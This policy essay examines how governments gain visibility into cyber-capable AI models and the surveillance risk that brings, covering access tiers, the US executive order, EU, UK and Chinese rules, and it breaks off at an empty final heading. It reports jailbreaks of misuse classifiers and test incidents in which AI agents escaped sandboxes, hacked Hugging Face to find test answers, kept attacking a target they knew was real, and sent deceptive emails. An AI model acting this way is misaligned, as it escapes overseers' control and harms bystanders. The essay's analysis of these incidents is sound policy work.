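# Government visibility into the deployment of cyber-capable AI, and the risk of state surveillance

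## Cyber-capable AI models and what there is to see when they are deployed

A cyber-capable AI model can find, exploit or repair flaws in software at or near the level of a skilled professional. By late 2026 the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI sold access to such models, and banks, software makers, utilities and government agencies were using them to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Criminals and hostile states would like to use the same models to attack other people's systems. Governments therefore want visibility into deployment, meaning they want to know who can use a model, what it can do, what people use it for and what goes wrong. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 created one way to get this information, a voluntary federal review of some new models before release.

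Much of this knowledge comes from records about people and companies, and some of the agencies best able to judge a hacking tool also conduct hacking operations. A government that sees more may stop more attacks, but it may also gain a new store of surveillance data or new ways into phones and networks. Which outcome is more likely depends a good deal on what the government sees, which can range from a model's test score to the questions a named person asked it.

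### Finding a flaw, exploiting it, repairing it

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a program to give selected defenders a head start. It reports that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could exploit, and a zero-day is one that the software's maker does not yet know of or has not fixed.

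*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple procedure for finding security vulnerabilities. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated computing environment and give the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, guesses where it might fail and runs the program to check the guess. It either finds nothing or writes a bug report with steps to reproduce the problem and a small demonstration exploit. Another run of the model then judges whether the bug is real and whether it matters. One such search found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000.

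*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a proof of concept, which shows that someone can trigger a bug, from an exploit, which gives the attacker something, such as the power to run code on the victim's machine. Mythos Preview was far better at developing exploits than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts; when Carlini and colleagues re-ran the experiment, Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit overnight and had a working one by morning. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built a harder test, ExploitBench, from 41 patched flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview gained full code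 execution on 21 of them.

Repair lags behind discovery. The model can draft patches and sort bug reports, but when Anthropic made its announcement, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. People had to check the serious reports before sending them to maintainers, who then had to fix the code. In the meantime, whoever ran the search holds a list of unfixed flaws in widely used software.

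Some observers thought Anthropic had oversold Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes one of their arguments, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the model on a range of cyber benchmarks. This suggests that Mythos was not unique, but it gives little reason to doubt the capability, since two companies appear to have had it. Both have since released newer models. Anthropic's is Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduces a model that looks for exploitable flaws and develops fixes.

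### The same words from a defender and an attacker

A tester at a security firm hired by a hospital might ask a model to find machines on the hospital's network running out-of-date software, work out whether an intruder could get from the public Wi-Fi to the patient records, and prove it. An extortion gang would make the same request. OpenAI gives a shorter example, "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer planning to fix the code or a thief planning to attack it. The tester differs from the gang in having a contract with the hospital, but a prompt is poor evidence of a contract because anyone can claim to have one.

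A developer also cannot easily sell a model's defensive skills without its offensive ones. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically for either. Both came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which made the model better at patching vulnerabilities and at exploiting them. Such technology is called dual-use because it serves both protection and attack.

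Providers, the companies that run a model and sell access to it, have responded with tiered access, offering a more restricted version to everyone and a less restricted one to customers who prove who they are. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company released on June 9, share one underlying model but differ in their safeguards. The public Fable models have strict misuse classifiers, automated systems that flag or block requests that look harmful. These stop clearly dangerous requests, ambiguous ones such as searches for vulnerabilities, and, as a margin of safety, some that are probably innocent. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most applications using the current version pass flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model.

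So the hospital's tester, working with Fable, would often get second-rate help or none. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that safeguards on the public models block most cyber work. Defenders have made similar complaints about OpenAI's tools. In CyberScoop's *Where's the Trump administration line on AI regulation?*, an executive at the security firm Checkmarx objected to a rule that let users scan local files but not online code repositories, where developers keep much of their work.

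The tester's firm must apply to use Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as incident response and checking reported flaws. Red Team Access, for up to 75 users per organization, covers authorized break-in tests. Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. A hospital that relies on outside testers cannot apply for them. The firm must apply in its own name, presumably for Red Team Access, and then seek separate approval to work for clients. Usually, the hospital receives finished reports and never prompts the model itself.

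OpenAI runs a comparable program, Daybreak, which has Blue and Red tiers, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Approved users get fewer refusals, as OpenAI explained about its earlier program for GPT-5.5. The two companies initially differed on how many users to admit. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, when about 40 organizations were getting Mythos Preview.

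### Five levels of visibility

Checking identities creates records, and monitoring what approved users do creates more. An official could learn about the hospital test at five levels, listed below from least to most intrusive. A level is more intrusive if someone has to record more ordinary, lawful use to produce the information.

| Level | What it contains | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test results | What a model can do under test conditions | Provider, outside evaluators, government institutes that run tests |
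| 2. Access list | Organizations, and sometimes people, approved to use the model | Provider; cloud companies, for customers who come through them |
| 3. Incident reports | Attacks, misuse and failures of safeguards | The customer or victim, the provider, any agency they notify |
| 4. Combined statistics | Totals across many users | Provider; customers, for what they find and fix |
| 5. Named prompts | Requests and answers tied to an account or a person | Provider, customer or cloud company, depending on the contract |

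Test results describe a model's abilities and contain no information about its users. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target. AISI tracks such results to help governments prepare. An official can learn from them that a hospital with weak security has good reason to hire a tester, but not whether any hospital has hired one. Even full test transcripts reveal nothing about users. Anthropic gave ExploitBench's creators the complete record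 of its models' attempts, which concerned old browser bugs.

The access list is partly public. Anthropic named eleven launch partners for Mythos Preview, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, but did not name more than 40 other organizations with access. In June it added 150 more, some of them in healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also had access. By then, organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). An official with the full list would see the security firm, its tier and its permission to serve clients. The hospital would probably be missing, because Anthropic approves each service a firm offers and its published rules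 do not require the firm to name every client.

The application records behind the list contain more personal information. An individual who applies to Anthropic shows a passport or other photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* form asks whether the applicant is a government entity or works on behalf of one. Customers who use Anthropic's models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft link their cloud accounts, so those companies also know part of the list. Anthropic reviews applications for its top tier together with the US government. However, a list of organizations does not identify the people using the models. When the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026, Anthropic had to prevent foreign nationals from using them. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

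Incident reports follow an attack, a stolen account, or a jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards). The June controls followed such a report, from Amazon researchers who had prompted Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities. Anthropic has since promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. A hospital test that goes to plan produces no report, so the official learns nothing about it. If the model went beyond the agreed part of the network and disabled the appointment system, a report could name the hospital, the firm and the account. A false alarm could also lead to such a report, since an authorized test looks much like an attack, and the tester might then be listed in a government file as a suspect.

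Combined statistics add up many users' activity. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that partners using Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws. CyberScoop reports that more than 2,100 flaws were patched in three weeks with a product based on Opus 4.8. Neither figure identifies anyone, and the hospital test would add only a handful to such a total. But a count of hospital tests in one small state could identify a firm if it is the only one there that does them. To count what people do with a model, rather than what they choose to report, a provider also has to sort everyone's requests, including those of people who have done nothing wrong. For that reason, statistics rank above incident reports here, although a single incident report can do more harm to a particular person.

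An official who can read prompts with users' names attached sees which of the hospital's machines lack updates, which path leads to the patient records, and who found it and when. The model's answers might also contain passwords or parts of medical files. Such a transcript is close to a set of instructions for breaking into the hospital's systems, and it also records the tester's working day. Other users may reveal more about themselves. A journalist who asks a model whether a phone shows signs of spyware reveals a fear that someone is spying on it, and perhaps the identity of a source.

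Where prompts are stored varies. Anthropic keeps them for 30 days by default on Fable models and plans to let eligible customers store them on their own infrastructure. Its verification program also requires retention, with some exemptions. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the program as a trade in which security specialists accept closer monitoring in exchange for looser filters.

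All of this assumes that a provider runs the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, with no access list, no provider to compile statistics and no prompts stored outside the user's own machines. Officials then have only test results and incident reports. CyberScoop cites an AISI estimate that open-source and foreign models trail the American frontier by four to seven months. Closely monitoring the hospital's contractor may therefore reveal nothing about a gang that is willing to wait for a comparable open-weight model.

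### Two routes to surveillance

Visibility could contribute to surveillance in two ways, which call for different protections. The first is the user-data route, in which the government learns about a model's users from access files, incident reports or prompts. The second is the tools route, in which the government gains a model that is good at breaking into systems, or early knowledge of software flaws, and can use either against people who have never used an AI model.

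The five levels rank intrusiveness only along the user-data route. Test results expose no user, but they may matter most on the tools route, because an agency needs access to a model to test it. Anthropic has offered designated government partners expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and has agreed to take part in a federal clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* reported that the National Security Agency, which protects government systems and spies on foreign ones, was testing Mythos even though the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Agencies can also become customers, so they could acquire the tools even if no visibility scheme existed. According to Axios' source, government applicants to OpenAI's program went through the same vetting as commercial ones.

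Suppose the hospital's tester discovers a zero-day in the remote-login software that staff use from home, and that thousands of other organizations run the same software. An agency that obtains the prompts learns the tester's name and the hospital's weak points. Deleting the names from the record protects the tester, but an agency that obtains only the technical finding before the software's maker has fixed the flaw can still use it against any of those other organizations.

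## What governments can see today

American officials were already testing some new models before June 2026, with the developers' permission. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their public release. These agreements did not provide for public reporting or include every leading developer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to similar reviews, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) coordinates these reviews.

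Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a leading role in this work. By the end of June, before the order's review process existed, the administration had also forced one company to withdraw two models and obtained the names of the first customers for another company's model.

### Executive Order 14409

The process begins with a classified benchmark. Trump's order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to devise tests of models' advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, lead the work. They may share assessments with developers as they see fit. A developer that has not seen the tests cannot know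 whether its model will cross the threshold, so it can ask the government during development.

The director of the NSA then decides whether the model is a covered frontier model. The director must first consult the president's science adviser, the head of CISA, and the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. None of them has a veto. The order contains no appeal procedure, and its closing provisions prevent anyone from using it to enforce a right against the government in court.

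A developer that takes part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Public release may come later still, though news reports often shorten this to 30 days before release. The order does not define access, which could mean an account on the developer's servers or a copy of the model. It calls for rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The rule on use matters most for surveillance, because it could stop an agency from taking a model it received for testing and running it against a target. Trump left the content of that rule to a framework that officials would write later.

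The government and the developer also choose together which trusted partners get early access, to strengthen critical infrastructure. Trump's order also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain covered models where appropriate. A small hospital that now hires an outside tester might therefore eventually get such a model itself, and it would be on a list that officials had helped to write.

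The order creates no licensing system. Its clause on the subject reads "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory license, so officials cannot cite the order's provisions on new models as authority for one. Defense One (2026) describes this as an explicit prohibition, which is slightly too strong. Another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used such a power ten days later. Just Security points out that Trump could not lawfully have created a licensing system by order without a supporting statute.

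Of the five levels of visibility, the order gives the government test results (level 1) and the part of the access list (level 2) that covers partners who receive a model early. Apart from a voluntary clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, it has no provisions on incident reports, usage statistics or users' prompts. Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who hack with AI, but prosecutors must still obtain records through existing legal means. An official relying on the order alone might learn that a new model can break into a poorly defended hospital network and that a particular security firm had early access to it, but not what the firm's tester asked the model.

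Even the test results may be incomplete. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria for covered models are narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. Officials may also ask participating companies for details about how they built and trained a model and what they found when they tested it with their own attacks. Officials would learn more from these answers than from a test score, still without exposing any users. But the government would then hold sensitive technical details that hostile states would like to steal.

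DiMolfetta (2026) reported in August that, according to a top official, the NSA wants access to "all" AI models. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On August 4, White House staff went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that those present agreed to it. Outsiders know about the text only from people whom officials briefed that week.

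According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, a covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. "Closed-source" means that the developer keeps the model's files to itself. The other two terms have no clear definition, and a second source gave Nolan the same account. Those terms may also cover more than the order, which bases its threshold on cyber capabilities alone. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon surely poses a national security risk, but it might score poorly on a hacking test. Without the text, an outsider cannot tell whether officials have widened the review or described the NSA's threshold loosely.

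The framework excludes open models and says explicitly that it does not restrict them after release. The government loses less at level 1 than it might seem, because CAISI or the NSA can download a published open-weight model and test it like anyone else. But officials do lose early access, and with it any time to warn hospitals and banks before attackers have the model too. Nolan notes that the exclusion appears to cover the models Washington worries about most, the open-weight releases of the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A voluntary American process would probably have covered few of those anyway.

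During the review period, the framework requires high-security storage for the model and detailed logs of who accesses it. The logs cover people who handle the model before release, not its later customers. They would help catch someone stealing the model. They could also help show whether an official had used it for something other than testing, but only if someone outside the agency could read them, and the briefed sources did not describe any such arrangement. The framework would also limit access for "employees", which Nolan takes to mean that a company's own staff could not freely use their model while the government examined it.

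Officials from more than one office will carry out the review. The officials encouraged companies to send models as close as possible to the version they plan to sell. This makes sense because results from an early version might not apply to the finished product, but it leaves little time to fix any problems that testers find.

The trusted partners remain unknown. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, it is also unclear whether they can include foreign governments. The EU declined to comment, and the UK did not answer.

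There are good reasons to classify some of this. A developer who knew the test questions could train a model to fail them, and a hostile state could learn from them which attacks the NSA fears. Those reasons do not apply to the definition of a covered model or the rules for choosing partners. Tech Policy Press proposed that officials keep the hacking tests secret but publish a screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether they faced review. On September 9, a group of advocates asked Trump to release the framework, in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington policy group. Several senators also wrote to the administration for information, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The framework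 was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it.

The administration has since started other work alongside the framework. Its AI task force, which it calls the Super Intelligence Force, adopted a charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to address how the government should handle the technology. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on AI risks, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On December 3 six companies agreed to dates for voluntary commitments under the White House Accord, including hiring outside auditors by December 31. Stan (2026) lists all the commitments in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They concern the companies'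 internal controls, and none changes the pre-release review or gives officials access to usage records.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, a week after Trump signed the order. On June 12 the Commerce Department placed both models under export controls and required Anthropic to cut off "any foreign national, whether inside the US or outside" (quoted in The National, 2026). Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology abroad, but American law can also treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the directive could reach a French engineer working in Chicago. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreigners, so it suspended both models for everyone.

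RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defense research institute, gives two grounds for the directive. The department was concerned about "emerging and foundational technologies", a category in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and there was a dispute over the jailbreak that the Amazon researchers had reported. In one case the jailbroken model identified a vulnerability and wrote code showing how to exploit it.

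Anthropic tested how much the jailbreak added to what an attacker could already do. Several weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, attackers could easily get elsewhere whatever the directive took away. Anthropic had a large commercial interest in this finding, but the department did not publish a competing analysis, and Anthropic complained at the time that the department had cited only a vague risk. At least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics wrote to the administration to express concern.

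On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations. By then Anthropic was working with officials on a new classifier. Anthropic reports that it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extremely strong. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

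When the models returned, Anthropic promised early access for government testers (level 1) and notices about jailbreaks and misuse (level 3). Officials will also be able to work alongside Anthropic's technical staff to test the safeguards that come with a new model and any that the company builds in response to a jailbreak. They will receive Anthropic's threat intelligence reports before the public does (levels 3 and 4). These reports describe how attackers have tried to use its models.

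Anthropic will also set aside computing power and staff for joint research. The commitments do not specify whether misuse notices would name accounts. A description of a new way to bypass a classifier need not identify anyone, but investigators could do little with a report on an active hacking group without some identifying details.

The nationality rule could have a lasting effect on what records providers keep. If Anthropic had known every user's citizenship, it could have cut off foreigners and kept serving Americans. Any provider that fears a similar directive now has a business reason to collect passport details from ordinary customers, even if no official asks it to. The access list would then expand beyond organizations and vetted professionals and become much closer to a register of users.

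### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the one for science and technology policy, asked it to restrict the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its release.

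On June 26, OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) doesn't name them but describes them as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Other accounts describe a larger role for officials. In a memo quoted by The Decoder, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". According to OpenAI, as reported in Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026), the company shared names and the government gave feedback. In all these accounts, officials saw the access list for an unreleased model (level 2) and had a chance to object to those on it.

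They took this interest in a model that OpenAI had rated below its highest level of cyber risk. The top version, Sol, found bugs in Firefox and in Chromium, the software on which Chrome runs, along with some of the building blocks of an exploit, but it did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI also reviews accounts that its classifiers flag, looking across several conversations to tell persistent attackers from security professionals. These reviews give OpenAI a detailed view of its users, but in its announcement it does not promise to share what it learns with the government.

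CAISI kept testing the model during the preview, and OpenAI engineers were in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light, and OpenAI released the model widely two days later. A White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. That is an accurate reading of the order. But OpenAI had watched the government force a competitor's product off the market two weeks before its own preview began, and critics have called the result de facto licensing.

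The two June episodes gave officials more information at level 2 than the August framework is known to give them. Officials who decide which customers may use a model have to know who those customers are, so controlling a release gives them part of the access list. The administration did not publicly ask for users' prompts in either episode.

### The European Union

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has legal powers where the American government relies on agreement. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026).

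These powers come from the EU's AI Act of 2024. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a provider's technical documents and any other information it needs to check compliance, but it must state the legal basis and purpose of each demand. If the answers are not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission test the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code. Providers of models that pose what the act calls systemic risk must also report serious incidents. As adopted, the act presumes such a risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A European developer can therefore use a published number to work out whether it is likely to face these duties, while an American developer has to ask the NSA.

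The Commission is therefore entitled to levels 1 and 3. Its right to anything more is less certain. "Further information" might include usage statistics or even some prompts if the Commission needed them to judge compliance, though European data protection law would restrict what it could do with personal data.

Its first significant case concerns incidents, disclosed by Anthropic and OpenAI, in which AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both, possibly that month. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers such testing. If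 they are right, the Commission has strong powers over a model once it is on sale but little right to see what happens in the laboratory beforehand, which is when the American review takes place.

### The United Kingdom

The UK's AISI has no comparable power to compel companies, so it relies on them to grant access to their models, which can be extensive. In July 2026 it tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with key cyber safeguards turned off and internet access, and the models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Nolan reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of them. They included creating fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sending deceptive emails. AISI is now building network controls and live monitoring to catch such behavior sooner.

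An ordinary customer could not have run that test, because the safeguards would have interfered. The people harmed or bothered were bystanders, so a ranking by user privacy leaves out this drawback of level 1.

British visibility also depends on American permission. AISI's British staff are foreign nationals, so the wording of the June 12 directive would have covered them. If the US government does not count foreign governments as trusted partners under the August framework, AISI may not get access to a covered model until American officials and companies have finished with it.

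### China

Chinese rules require the most extensive checks on users' identity and activity. China wrote them mainly to control what people publish online, and they apply to AI services whether or not the model is good at hacking. The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet Information Services*, in force since January 2023, cover services that generate text, images or sound. Providers must verify a user's real identity, for example by phone or identity card number, before letting that person publish through the service. They must also screen what users enter and what the system produces, and keep network logs.

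China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require a provider that finds someone using its service for illegal activity to restrict or stop the service, keep the relevant records and report to the authorities. They also forbid providers from collecting unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keeping prompts that identify users. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months and to assist the police and state security agencies.

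These rules do not clearly require a provider to keep every prompt from every user, because a network log may record only that an account connected at a certain time. But they often enable a provider to link an account to a real person, and the provider must preserve and report what a suspect did. The state can therefore reach level 5 for that suspect. If the hospital and its tester were in China and used a public AI service, a mistaken flag could lead the provider to send the authorities the tester's prompts and verified name.

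The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover a company that uses a model only internally or a foreign gang that runs an open-weight Chinese model on its own computers, so the Chinese government may know less about either than about someone who uses a public chatbot.

The table compares these arrangements. China has published rules that cover users' activity extensively. The United States has kept the framework for its review secret, but as far as outsiders know, the review does not examine users' prompts.

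| Country | Level of visibility | Legal basis | Are the rules public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: pre-release review | 1, and the names of early partners at 2 | Executive Order 14409; companies take part voluntarily | The order is public and the benchmark classified. The framework was unpublished in mid-October. |
| United States: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 1 and 3, with some of 4, under Anthropic's commitments | Export controls for the suspension; voluntary promises for the information | Anthropic published its commitments. The government published no general criteria for such a suspension. |
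| United States: GPT-5.6 preview | 1 and 2 | A White House request | No |
| European Union | 1 and 3, and further information needed to check compliance | AI Act | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 1 | Agreements with companies | No statute governs the tests. AISI publishes some results. |
| China | Verified identities at 2; reports of illegal use at 3; records of suspected users at 5 | Cybersecurity Law and rules on AI services | Yes |

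## The case for giving governments more visibility

The American review is voluntary and covers models that companies are preparing to release. Some people think this is far too little for such a dangerous technology. One of the most prominent is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells frontier models. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) compares these models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people "if designed or operated poorly". Amodei thinks a developer's own word that a frontier model is safe should not be enough to release it, just as an aircraft maker's word is not enough to put a new airliner into service.

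The case for giving governments more visibility has three premises. First, a model that can break into critical systems endangers the public, so its maker should not be the only one who knows what it can do. Second, companies have commercial reasons to say little about what goes wrong. Third, only a state can combine secret intelligence with company records, warn victims and compel a company to act.

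### The danger to bystanders

Chris Meserole warned in his testimony to a House subcommittee, *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), that small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government are especially exposed. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Skilled attackers may once have thought a rural hospital wasn't worth their time, but that changes when an AI agent can do most of the work. The hospital is at risk even if it has never bought an AI model. Hackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have already used such agents in their operations.

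Officials can help such places prepare only if they know what is coming. Meserole told the subcommittee that they should have known, but progress in AI caught policymakers off guard even though anyone could have followed the trend. In early 2025, researchers forecast that scores on a standard software engineering test would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year. The leading models reached about 80% by early 2026, and Mythos Preview then scored 93%.

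This part of the case supports giving governments test results (level 1) but does little to support collecting more than that. Meserole declined to recommend specific policies, but he advised governments to build on their existing channels with companies and to "focus on signal rather than volume". An agency that collected every customer's prompts would be prioritizing volume over signal.

### Three failures in testing

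In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with weaker safeguards than its customers get. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but they found a way to get it. They coordinated through a message board they had improvised and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, largely to find answers to the test.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what was happening. The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew of it. OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19, and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI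 went public on July 21, ten days after the break-in and about eight weeks after the first signs.

That announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun on July 23, of 141,006 test runs. By the next day, the company had found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic's instructions had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor that ran the tests. In the most serious case, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's real data, and it kept going after recognizing that the target was real.

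The earliest of these break-ins happened in April, so Anthropic took about three months to notice. It told the contractor and began contacting the victims on July 27, and told the public on July 30. The two victims it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

The third case is AISI's July test, in which models also acted against real people and organizations. AISI, a government body, ran the test and held the records, and it evidently did not stop the models in time. Public officials can make the same mistake as a company, so giving them more access to powerful models also creates more places where a test can go wrong.

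Supporters of visibility cite these cases as grounds for compulsory incident reports (level 3), but a deadline would not have sped up disclosure much. OpenAI went public a day after it understood what had happened, and Anthropic began telling victims after three days. Most of the delay at both companies came earlier, when nobody was reading the logs that contained the evidence closely enough. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

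The better argument for reports is that one company's report can prompt others to look for similar incidents. Anthropic found its three break-ins because OpenAI had published a report, and might otherwise have kept missing them. A rule that sent early warnings to a central agency could prompt such searches routinely. It would expose few ordinary users, because the logs in all three cases recorded tests, not customers' work. The reports could still contain sensitive material, including victims' stolen passwords and details of unfixed flaws.

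### Reasons to say little

A company that admits its models broke into someone else's network may lose customers and attract lawsuits. Amodei himself has written that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees but applies the point to Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it down. Karpf asks why the industry should police itself at all. This objection to who sets the rules strengthens the case for a public authority.

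The July disclosures give this suspicion some support. A week after OpenAI admitted its role, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report, while OpenAI had published seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI also disclosed that its models had affected more outside organizations than it first reported (ThaiCERT, 2026, *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape*). OpenAI published its full technical report on August 26. Some of this delay is innocent, because investigations take time and early accounts of a hack are often wrong.

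Anthropic's conduct is harder to fit to the theory. Its victims had noticed nothing, so it could probably have kept the break-ins secret, but it published anyway. The public still had to depend on Anthropic's choice to publish and on its own account of how serious the break-ins were. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei conceding the general problem in a passage on his company's safety reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

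This premise supports incident reports and some means of checking them. It could also support combined statistics (level 4), since a company might prefer not to reveal how often customers try to misuse its models. It gives governments no reason to learn the names of customers who have done nothing wrong.

### What only a state can do

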